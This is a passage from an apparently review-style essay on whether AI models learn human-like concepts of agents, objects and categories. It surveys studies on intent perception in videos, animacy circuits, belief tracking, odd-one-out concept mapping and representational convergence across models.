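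People watching 100 of these animations identified a shape's goal 78% of the time and correctly judged 89% of relationships as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Ying and colleagues compared people's judgements with those of SIMPLE, a program that estimates both shapes' goals, strengths and attitudes to each other, simulates the movements that would result, and revises its estimates where the simulation differs from the video. SIMPLE identified goals about as accurately as people did in three of the four kinds of scene, but less accurately when the shapes competed for a disc (59%, against 76% for people).

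Two neural systems did worse overall: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and SocialGNN, a network trained on these animations. Both judged goals much less accurately than relationships. SocialGNN got none of the relationships right in competitive scenes. It often mistook a tug-of-war for cooperation, since two shapes attached to one disc move together whether they are carrying it or fighting over it. Common motion is very helpful for finding objects, but it is misleading here. The conflict is visible in the disc, which moves less, and less smoothly, than it would if the shapes were cooperating.

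A version of SIMPLE without the physics identified only 35% of goals in scenes where the shapes had nothing to do with each other, so people's concept of an agent seems to draw on their concept of an object. To infer what someone is trying to do, an observer has to know what that person's surroundings and strength allow. A video predictor that is unreliable about whether solid objects block one another would therefore also misjudge what people are trying to do with them.

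However, SIMPLE was given the exact path of every shape, along with a physics engine and a planner suited to the shapes' world. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also much older than Gemini 4 Argon, which read most of the tipping-point pictures correctly.

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) covers 27 models that answer questions about real videos. Seven of them were also given simpler questions that tested whether they could see the relevant details. Six of the seven scored 70.5% to 86%, which was 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points higher than they scored on the questions that required reasoning about those details. For instance, models said that a surfer facing the shore was facing the wave. Models that did well on one of the six categories of question also tended to do well on the others, with rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.96. So there is little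 sign that some models are especially good at reasoning about intentions, as they might be if they had something like a separate core system for agents. But general differences in size and training could hide such a system.

### Which clips people find alike

A video model may contain social information that none of these tests detects. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, asked 245 people to watch three short clips at a time, each showing two people doing something together, and pick the odd one out. They used the 49,484 choices to estimate how similar people find each pair of clips. They then measured how much of the variation in these human similarity scores each model's own similarity scores explained. Because people's choices are noisy, a model could be expected to explain at most about 21%.

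The smaller version of V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2, explained 5.8%. A network given only one-sentence captions of the clips explained 13.4%, although the people had seen no captions. Garcia and Isik suggest that captions contain the kind of meaning that video models fail to capture, such as the difference between friends boxing for fun and strangers fighting in anger.

They then trained V-JEPA 2.1 further on people's choices about 200 of the clips, adjusting under 2% of its parameters. On the other 50 clips, it now explained 16.5%. Training it to imitate the caption network instead reached only 12.3%, so it had learned something from people's choices that the captions lacked. The training on people's choices also helped with an earlier release of the moving-shape animations, which have no faces or bodies. A probe trained to classify the interactions in them was right 55% of the time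 with the original model and 81% with the retrained one, which is close to how often people agree with one another.

Garcia and Isik conclude that social perception is already latent in video models and needs only the right training signal to bring it out. The retraining used so few clips and adjusted so few parameters that it can't have taught the model much about how people move, so most of the features it relies on probably came from predictive training. But before retraining, the model didn't weight those features as people do. Training a model to fill in missing video doesn't reward it for treating two clips as alike because both show someone being comforted, if one takes place on a beach and the other in a kitchen. The choices used for retraining came from students at one American university, so the retrained model may have learned that group's sense of which interactions belong together.

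### Persons and things in text

Language models constantly have to distinguish animate from inanimate things, because the difference affects which words can follow. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tested this with pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The first calls for a person, and the second more naturally for a thing or an event. For each sentence, the study took the model's average score for roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracted its average score for a similar number of inanimate nouns. A model passed a pair if the result was positive for the first sentence and negative for the second, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

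Llama 3.2 3B passed 49.7% of the 9,532 pairs, GPT-2 Small 49.5%, Gemma 3 4B 45.9% and Qwen 3 4B 45.1%. These figures probably understate the models' sensitivity. A model that scores +2 on the first sentence and +0.5 on the second has shifted in the right direction but still fails, because it leans towards people in general. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model trained only to predict text, is far smaller than the others, so the contrast between persons and things does not require a large model or any training on human ratings.

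Punzo and colleagues then looked for the circuit responsible, meaning the set of connections inside the model that produces the contrast. They ran the model on the "blinded" sentence but replaced the signals on selected connections with those from the "examined" sentence. If the selected connections carry the distinction, the model should now favour people. They measured this as

faithfulness = (patched − blinded) / (examined − blinded)

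where each term is the difference in average scores. If the "examined" sentence gives +3, the "blinded" one −1 and the patched run +2.4, faithfulness is 3.4/4, or 85%.

Qwen needed 1.74% of its connections to reach 85%, and the other three needed 7% to 13%, more than comparable studies have found for tasks such as comparing numbers. Removing the 20 most important connections nearly eliminated the contrast in all four models, but removing random ones did not. The models therefore use the distinction, at least on the pairs they pass, which are the only pairs Punzo and colleagues used to search for circuits.

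To see whether the circuits handle animacy in general, they changed the sentences, the nouns or both. The table shows how often the circuit alone gave the right answer:

| Model | New sentences | Names instead of nouns | Both changed | Whole model, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
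| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

With both changed, the whole models still did well but the circuits mostly failed, so other parts of the models must account for much of their success in those cases. Labelling one of these circuits "the model's concept of a living thing" would be wrong for most of the cases in the fourth column. The label would also be too broad because all the animate nouns were words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", and the experiment did not test words for animals, such as "dog".

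How language models distinguish animate from inanimate things can also depend on context. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), cited by Punzo and colleagues, found that the models adapt when a story treats a normally inanimate thing as animate, which a model using only a fixed list of words for living things would not do.

### What each character believes

A reader of the biscuit story has to keep track of two locations, the drawer where the biscuits are and the cupboard where the woman thinks they are. Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang (2024) tested whether two language models of about seven billion parameters also represent what is true separately from what a character believes. They used short stories in which a character either notices a change or misses it, and trained probes on the models' activity to read whether a statement was true in the story and whether it was true as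 far as the character knew. The probes could read both. When the researchers pushed the activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' performance on questions about beliefs changed sharply.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out in more detail how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B answers such questions. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, for example by filling a container with a drink, and may or may not see what the other does. The model marks each character, object and state with a kind of index that records its order in the story, and links the indices that belong to the same event. When a question asks what a character believes, the model uses the indices for the character and the object to find the matching state. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further marker lets the model add the observed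 character's actions to what the observer knows. Copying these indices from the model's run on one story into its run on another changed its answers as this account predicts.

By the standard of the three grades, these models use a separate record for each character. The record contains less than a human concept of belief, since it only tracks who did or saw what. Using it is close to following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, which is the simpler explanation of the infants' success. Both groups studied models that were trained further after their predictive training, and this may have strengthened the mechanism.

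Models that pass false-belief tests can fail when the story changes slightly. In 2023, Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that a person who reads the label will believe the bag contains chocolate. It gave the same answer when the bag was transparent plastic, even though the person could see the popcorn. The same year, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested many models on several kinds of social reasoning and found that success often depended on shallow cues. Ying and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that neural networks can't infer beliefs robustly. But the models tested are more than three years old, so the studies are better evidence of how a text predictor can pass the familiar version of a test without having the concept than of what current models can do.

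### Agents, or talk about agents

There is a good argument that predicting text forces a model to represent agents, because writers and the people they write about act for reasons. If a character in a novel lies about where he was on Tuesday, a model that tracks what he did, what he said and who heard it can predict a slip two hundred pages later. Memorising every possibility would not work. If each of five characters may or may not know each of six facts, there are 2³⁰, or over a billion, patterns of who knows what. Keeping a record for each character and updating it as the story goes on works better.

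The opposing argument is that a text predictor learns how people talk about agents, which is easier than learning to represent them as agents. Writers often state what characters want and think, and they follow conventions. For example, a detective who says the case is closed is usually wrong. A model can use these patterns to predict text without any general expectation about how agents behave. Some tests of social understanding can't distinguish this from representing agents as agents. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) describes one that uses silent clips of two triangles. People tend to describe what one triangle does to the other with words such as "coaxing" or "mocking". The tested model gets each clip as a single image of sampled frames and is scored on the description it writes. A model could score well by having learned which words people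 use for shapes that follow and bob.

The two accounts make different predictions when the way people talk about something doesn't match how it behaves. People say, for example, that a storm is determined to ruin a wedding. A model that has learned only how people talk about agents should continue such a sentence fluently, and might also predict that the storm will go round a mountain to reach the wedding. A model that represents agents as agents should continue the sentence in the same way but predict that the storm will go where the wind takes it. It should also predict that a bridesmaid who finds the road closed will look for another route, even if the story never mentions what she wants.

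The belief experiments are evidence against the view that models learn only how people talk about agents. Changing a model's record of what one character believes changes its answer in a predictable way, and a model that had learned only associations between phrases would have no such record to change. The animacy results fit either account, because "examined by the doctor" both describes what doctors do and is a common sequence of words. The evidence that models represent goals is weaker than the evidence that they represent beliefs. In the research on video models, the frame predictor learned some regularities of purposeful movement, such as short paths, but not what any particular agent preferred.

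### Companies and robots

It is harder to say whether a model's concept of an agent covers the same things as the human concept, because people disagree about what counts as an agent. Companies, for example, own property, sign contracts and get sued, and newspapers report what they want and fear. Many people regard such reports as shorthand for what the staff want and fear. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, partly because its judgements can differ from those of its members.

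Suppose three directors agree that their company should recall a toaster only if it is both faulty and dangerous. Ann thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is faulty but harmless, and Cem thinks it would be dangerous if it were faulty, but that it isn't. Two of the three think the toaster is faulty, and two think a fault would be dangerous, but only Ann favors a recall. If the company follows the majority view on each question, it will recall the toaster even though most of its directors oppose that. Someone who wanted to predict the recall would do better to track the company's reasoning than to count how many directors favor a recall.

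People also disagree about whether robots and AI systems are agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. A chess program and the shapes in the grid both meet this condition. People who think an agent must be able to feel something or be responsible for its actions would exclude both. A predictive objective favours Dennett's broad category, because treating anything that pursues goals as an agent improves a model's predictions, whatever the thing is made of.

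Researchers also have to decide how to treat borderline cases, such as robots and companies, when they write their tests. Punzo and colleagues took their nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words by meaning. WordNet classifies robots as artefacts, one of the categories they used for inanimate nouns, although a robot can be the agent in a sensible sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the robot". It classifies companies as groups, a category they used for neither animate nor inanimate nouns.

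An assistant that has to apply the concept can't leave such cases out. If its user tells it to change a delivery date once everyone affected has agreed, it might count a yes from the supplier's chatbot as agreement without asking the driver, who learns on Saturday night that they have to work on Sunday.

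## Does predicting human text pass on human categories?

The writer of a recipe has already sorted the kitchen into saucepans, lids and spoons, and the recipe's words mark those categories. A video of the kitchen has no such marks. Suppose a model treats saucepans and buckets as the same kind of thing. Each time a writer mentions one of them, the model has to split its probability evenly between the two words, for a penalty of about 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5). A model that separates them as the writer does can bring the penalty close to zero.

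Text prediction therefore directly rewards a model for adopting the categories of the people who wrote the text. A model that inherits these categories doesn't need the innate structure or the years of handling objects that people needed to form them. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* offers early evidence for this inheritance argument. It found that language models organise concepts much like WikiData, a public database of facts maintained by volunteers, and that they seem to learn this organisation from raw text.

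The argument also implies limits on what text can pass on. Writers seldom mention what every reader already knows from seeing and touching things, such as the colour of an ordinary saucepan. Writers in different languages categorise things differently, and nobody has written about things that are still undiscovered.

### Which of three things does not belong?

Psychologists can map people's categories by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. The third picture sets the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together if the third picture shows a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it shows wine, which is more like milk than a tomato is.

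With 1,854 everyday objects, there are about 1.06 billion possible sets of three. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, or 0.44% of the total, and used a program to infer the rest. The program gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. To get the similarity s of two objects, it multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. It then assumes that people who see i, j and k will pick k as the odd one out with probability

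P(k) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k))]

The numbers start out random. The program adjusts them to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero.

Suppose one number stands for food and another for drink. The tomato has 2 and 0, milk and wine both have 2 and 2, and the table has 0 and 0. The tomato and the milk then have a similarity of 4, and the table has a similarity of 0 to both, so people should pick the table as the odd one out 96% of the time. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 8 and the other pairs have 4, so people should pick the tomato 96% of the time.

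The program doesn't label the dimensions it finds. Researchers look at the objects that score highest on each dimension and give it a label, such as "animal-related" or "red". People's choices yielded 66 dimensions.

### Millions of questions for two chatbots

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two models the same 4.7 million questions. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a description of each object and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. For each model they kept 66 dimensions, a number they chose to match the human result. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. A simple classifier that used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories was right 83.4% of the time with ChatGPT's, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with people's.

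People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, but neither model did. The models tended to divide things more finely by kind. ChatGPT, for instance, had separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals. This pattern is roughly what we would expect for ChatGPT from the inheritance argument, since people write more about what a thing is for than about how it looks. The pattern is more surprising for Gemini, which could see the colours.

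Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They tested whether scenes that scored similarly on the dimensions evoked similar brain activity. By this measure, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as people's own, and Gemini's about 85%. The match was closest in regions that respond selectively to places, bodies and faces. Any description that separates faces from places should do fairly well there, so the match doesn't show that the models and the brain work the same way. The study also reports a figure of 85.9%, which measures how well Gemini's dimensions predict Gemini's own choices, as a share of the best possible result, and not how well Gemini agrees with people.

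### Models trained only to predict

Both chatbots had further training after learning to predict text, so they can't show what prediction achieves by itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used models without this further training, mainly Llama 3 70B. They gave it 24 descriptions, each followed by the word it describes, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The model supplied the right word 89% of the time. The researchers treated the model's internal activity for the description as its representation of the concept.

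A simple rule using this activity assigned objects to human categories with 90.6% accuracy. It predicted people's odd-one-out choices 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree, no method would be expected to exceed about 67.7%. The model's score was therefore a little over halfway between guessing and that ceiling. It did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture.

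Researchers can therefore decode human categories of common objects from a model trained only to predict text. It is less clear how much the model uses them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that language models produce text one token at a time and don't necessarily use these representations to do it.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,442 words, for example on how exciting "flower" is and how much people experience it by smelling or through movements of the torso. They checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for ratings that did not directly concern the senses or movement, compared with only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Models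 that had also trained on images came closer to people on visual ratings.

### Robins, penguins and compression

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with human categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers took each model's vector (a list of numbers) for every item and sorted the vectors into compact groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. The groups' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

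BERT, a much older and smaller model that learned by filling in missing words, scored 0.60. Even word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, did about as well as modern models. Broad human categories must be prominent in text if such simple methods can recover them.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name. If a model matched human judgments, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38.

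To explain the difference, they scored groupings by how well they compress the items:

L = I + βD

I = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

Here n is the number of items, n_c is the number in group c, and D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. I is the information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is. The weight β was 1, and a lower L is better. Putting eight animals in one group gives I = 0, but if the animals are very different, D might be 4, so L = 4. Giving each animal its own group makes D = 0 but I = 3, so L = 3. Two groups of four, one of birds and one of fish, give I = 1. If D is then 0.25, L is 1.25, the best of the three.

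The groups found in the models' vectors had lower L than the human categories, regardless of the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these preserve distinctions they need for flexible reasoning.

Part of this result probably comes from the method. K-means searches for groups with the least spread, and D measures that same spread. The old experiments recorded people's ratings but no distances, so scoring the human categories requires distances from a model. A category such as clothing, which depends partly on what people do with things, may be spread out in a model's space even if it is compact in people's minds.

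The typicality result also depends on how researchers measure it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that typicality scores can change with the choice of layer and with whether researchers represent a category by its name or by the average of its members. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues predicted human ratings on particular scales, such as how fast animals are, the correlation exceeded 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale. This result shows that a text predictor can represent fine distinctions within a category, although it doesn't measure typicality.

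### More capable models are not always closer to people

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of human-like answers. Models without this training are worse at answering questions, so their answers may understate what they represent, and the result is weaker evidence against prediction as the source of human-like categories than it seems. Larger models were generally closer to people, but GPT-5.4 was less human-like than some open models that score far lower on a difficult reasoning test. Models matched people better on typical and concrete things than on words with several meanings.

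Adding images to the training data doesn't reliably make models more human-like. When Studdiford and colleagues controlled for other differences between models, those also trained on images were less human-like. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested models that place text and images in a shared space against people's judgements. The models matched those judgements most closely for pairs of images and least closely for pairs of texts.

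Abstract concepts seem to transfer less well. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how often people and 21 models drew on bodily, internal, social and verbal associations for such concepts. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. This is worrying for goals that mention harm or fairness, but a model and a person can associate a concept with different things and still apply it to the same cases. For example, a model might associate "unfair" with courts and a person might associate it with a sinking feeling, while both call the same acts unfair.

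### What human judgements repaired in vision models

Learning names such as "lizard" does not fully teach a vision model how people organise the world. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that one standard image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. They retrained this and other vision models to judge similarity more as people do. First they applied a linear transformation to one model's representation to fit people's odd-one-out choices. They then used this "teacher" to produce similarity judgements for many new sets of pictures, and trained the other models on those judgements.

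They tested the models on new human choices at three levels of abstraction. The table gives the range of accuracy across models:

| What the three pictures show | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Things within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Things on either side of a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

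A model's score can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other because the model is scored against the majority's choice, which individuals don't always share. Retraining helped most with broad comparisons, and it moved lizards closer to other animals. In 32 of 40 tests, it also improved the models' ability to learn a category from a single labelled picture.

Several of these models had learned from human labels or captions, so the need for retraining doesn't show that prediction in particular is the problem. In the broad comparisons, a classifier trained on labels scored lowest before retraining, and DINOv2, which was trained without them, scored highest. Training rewards a classifier for telling lizards from leaves, but not for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to leaves. Predicting hidden parts of an image doesn't reward that either. Text may help more, since people write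 that both lizards and dogs eat, sleep and die. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trained on a great deal of text, did only about as well as the better vision models did before retraining.

A linear transformation of the original model was enough to make the teacher, so the original model must already have contained much of the information about broad categories. Human choices mainly changed the weight given to each feature, as they did with the social clips that Garcia and Isik used.

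Human categories for common objects can be clearly decoded from models, especially those trained to predict text. The models' answers to similarity questions suggest that they also use these categories, but none of these studies altered the categories inside a model to see whether its answers changed. The evidence that models and people draw the same category boundaries covers typical members much better than unusual ones.

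### Two kinds of blue

Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (siniy) and light blue (goluboy), while English uses "blue" for both. A model trained only on English can learn one set of colour boundaries from its text, and a model trained only on Russian can learn another, although both might predict their own data equally well. A model trained on both languages has to represent both ways of dividing the colours and infer which one a speaker is using.

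According to *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026), people in different populations largely agree on the best examples of colours, but language and culture influence where they draw the boundaries. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined the colour names that models use in ten languages and found that related languages did not produce similar patterns. It attributes the differences mainly to how the models were trained. A model's colour boundaries in a language may therefore depend both on how speakers use the colour words and on how much of that language the model was trained on.

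Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, looked for such differences in 196 basic concepts across 81 languages. For each language, they ranked pairs of words by how similarly each of two older text models represented them, then compared the rankings between languages. On a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means no relation, the average score was 0.91 with one model and 0.93 with the other. Words for things like properties, time and numbers matched better across languages (0.87 and 0.92) than words for nature and motion (0.92 and 0.98).

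That order is surprising if all infants start with the same core concepts of how things move. But the study involved no human participants, and both models received each word without context. The models may also represent some of the 81 languages poorly, which would make speakers' concepts look more different than they are. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a text model's categories vary with the language of its input than that people's categories vary with the language they speak.

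### Cases that no text has settled

If a park sign bans vehicles, human text leaves little doubt that the ban covers cars, but writers disagree about bicycles, and hardly anyone has discussed a child riding a motorised suitcase.

When writers disagree, a good predictor learns how common each opinion is. Suppose 70% of writers count bicycles as vehicles. A model that gives this answer a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39. Training therefore favours the model that represents both opinions, but that model still can't determine from this which opinion the park's managers hold. The same problem arises with hate speech. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) notes that even trained annotators systematically disagree about it.

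No training example penalises either answer about the suitcase, so the model's answer depends on how it generalises from other cases. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested this kind of generalisation in Pythia and OLMo 3, two families of models trained only to predict text. It used 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and being fast. A model that has learned how the two are connected should assign "fast" about the same probability for red airplanes as for airplanes in general, but a lower probability for airplanes with broken engines.

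The models learned to ignore irrelevant details. The smallest Pythia model passed the comparison with red airplanes 71.4% of the time, and two of the larger ones did so 95.5% of the time. But models of every size ranked "fast" lower for airplanes with broken engines than for red airplanes only 45% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on whether strong engines make "fast" more likely fell from 81.9% to about 50% as models got larger.

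Because existing text is so varied, Mun and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories with two invented categories added. "Valins" are poor, and "pezzdens" are fast. When the added text only repeated the rule, the model kept applying it despite irrelevant details (90% of comparisons) but almost never made the feature more likely when the context supported it (3%). Text that showed how context matters raised the second figure to 62% but lowered the first to 35%. Training on a mixture of all kinds of text gave the best overall result, but the model passed only 51% of comparisons. These models had 68 million parameters, so larger ones might learn more from the same text.

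Current models can place new words in existing categories. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 read 40 invented verbs in context and correctly classified each as a verb of giving or of moving. But the context in that test made the right category clear, whereas the suitcase's category is itself in doubt.

For rare and disputed cases, these studies show at most that a model can decode the relevant category from text, not that it applies the category where people would. The broken-engine cases are evidence that it may not. People who disagree about whether a motorised suitcase is a vehicle can still agree that the sign is there to protect walkers, and can ask how fast the child is going.

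## Does agreement among models show that there is one ontology to find?

Networks that different teams train separately often represent the same things in similar ways. If this happens because they all model the same world, people may have arrived at the same categories, since they live in that world too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) is the best-known version of this idea. It proposes that networks with different architectures, training goals and data are approaching a single statistical model of the reality behind their data. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but its main support comes from measurements of trained models.

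### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured how much two models agree about which inputs are most alike. A model turns each input into a list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are close. For each input, they find its k nearest neighbours in each model, count how many appear in both sets, and divide by k. The score is the average of these fractions over all inputs.

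Here is an invented example with four items and k = 1, in which a vision model gets photographs and a language model gets their captions:

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Orange | 0 |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Racket | 0 |
| Orange | Lemon | Lemon | 1 |
| Racket | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | 1 |

The score is 2/4 = 0.5. Each item has only three possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would score 1/3 on average. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1) for n items.

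Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using k = 10. Models that did well on many of 19 test tasks had similar neighbours, while weak models varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects poor agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

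They also cite experiments in which researchers joined two networks. A single linear layer was enough to feed a vision model's output into a language model, which could then describe pictures. But the researchers had to train that layer, so it may do some of the translating itself, as a probe can.

### Why better models might grow more alike

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. Every additional task rules out representations that can't support it, larger networks are more likely to find the best of those that remain, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

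They also prove a result for an idealised world made of separate events, in which every sensor records each event in its own way but never confuses two events. The learners are contrastive, meaning that they train to distinguish observations made close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity such a learner assigns to a and b becomes, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

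where P(a, b) is the probability of observing the two close together. If umbrellas turn up near rain five times as often as chance would predict, K is log 5, or about 1.6. Photographs and captions that never confuse two events preserve these frequencies, so learners trained on either would end up with the same similarities.

Real captions leave things out. Huh and colleagues accept that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but objects that the endpoint is unclear. Huh and colleagues define reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation that other representations could match.

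### Wide layers and lucky matches

Neighbour overlap is a local measure, because it uses only the few items nearest to each item. Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which in effect correlates one model's full table of similarities with the other's.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width, because CKA is well above zero even for random numbers when each item's list of numbers is long compared with the number of items. The other is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so their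 best score is more likely to be high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They then found the threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. A score s above τ becomes

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and any other score becomes zero. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this calibration. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are near one another but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

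In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration can itself remove a trend. Suppose that a small language model scores 0.40 against a vision model, with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.50, with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the larger model now looks less similar to the vision model. They found that the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair that matched best. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family.

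When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. Global convergence therefore remains an open question, and the evidence on both sides is thin, since the LLaMA-1 comparison includes only three model sizes. They also found that a simpler way of scaling the numbers beforehand reversed the trends for one family's middle layers, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Even the agreement on neighbours may therefore depend partly on how researchers process the data.

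### Which things go together, and how far apart

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them, so their comparison changed two things at once. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by using a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, more capable models still shared more links, much as they shared more neighbours.

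The researchers then reduced the weight of each shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed about the distance. One rule left 16% of the weight when one distance was 20% longer than the other. Under that rule, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for tree links. Under a rule ten times stricter, both scores fell to about 6% of their original values. The advantage of capable models also shrank, which is more informative because any such rule lowers the score.

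Shi and colleagues point out that the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one.

Two models that agree on which items are neighbours may still not share an ontology, because categories also need boundaries. Both models might place tomatoes next to cucumbers, but the boundary around "fruit" could include tomatoes in one and exclude them in the other.

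Agreement on neighbours also depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours as they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

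Comparing the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million items is a much finer test than comparing ten out of 1,024, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to this change. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same. Both results fit the view that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members within them differently.

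### Shared input, different reasoning

Models can also represent a problem in similar ways and then solve it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and tested two larger models as a check. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

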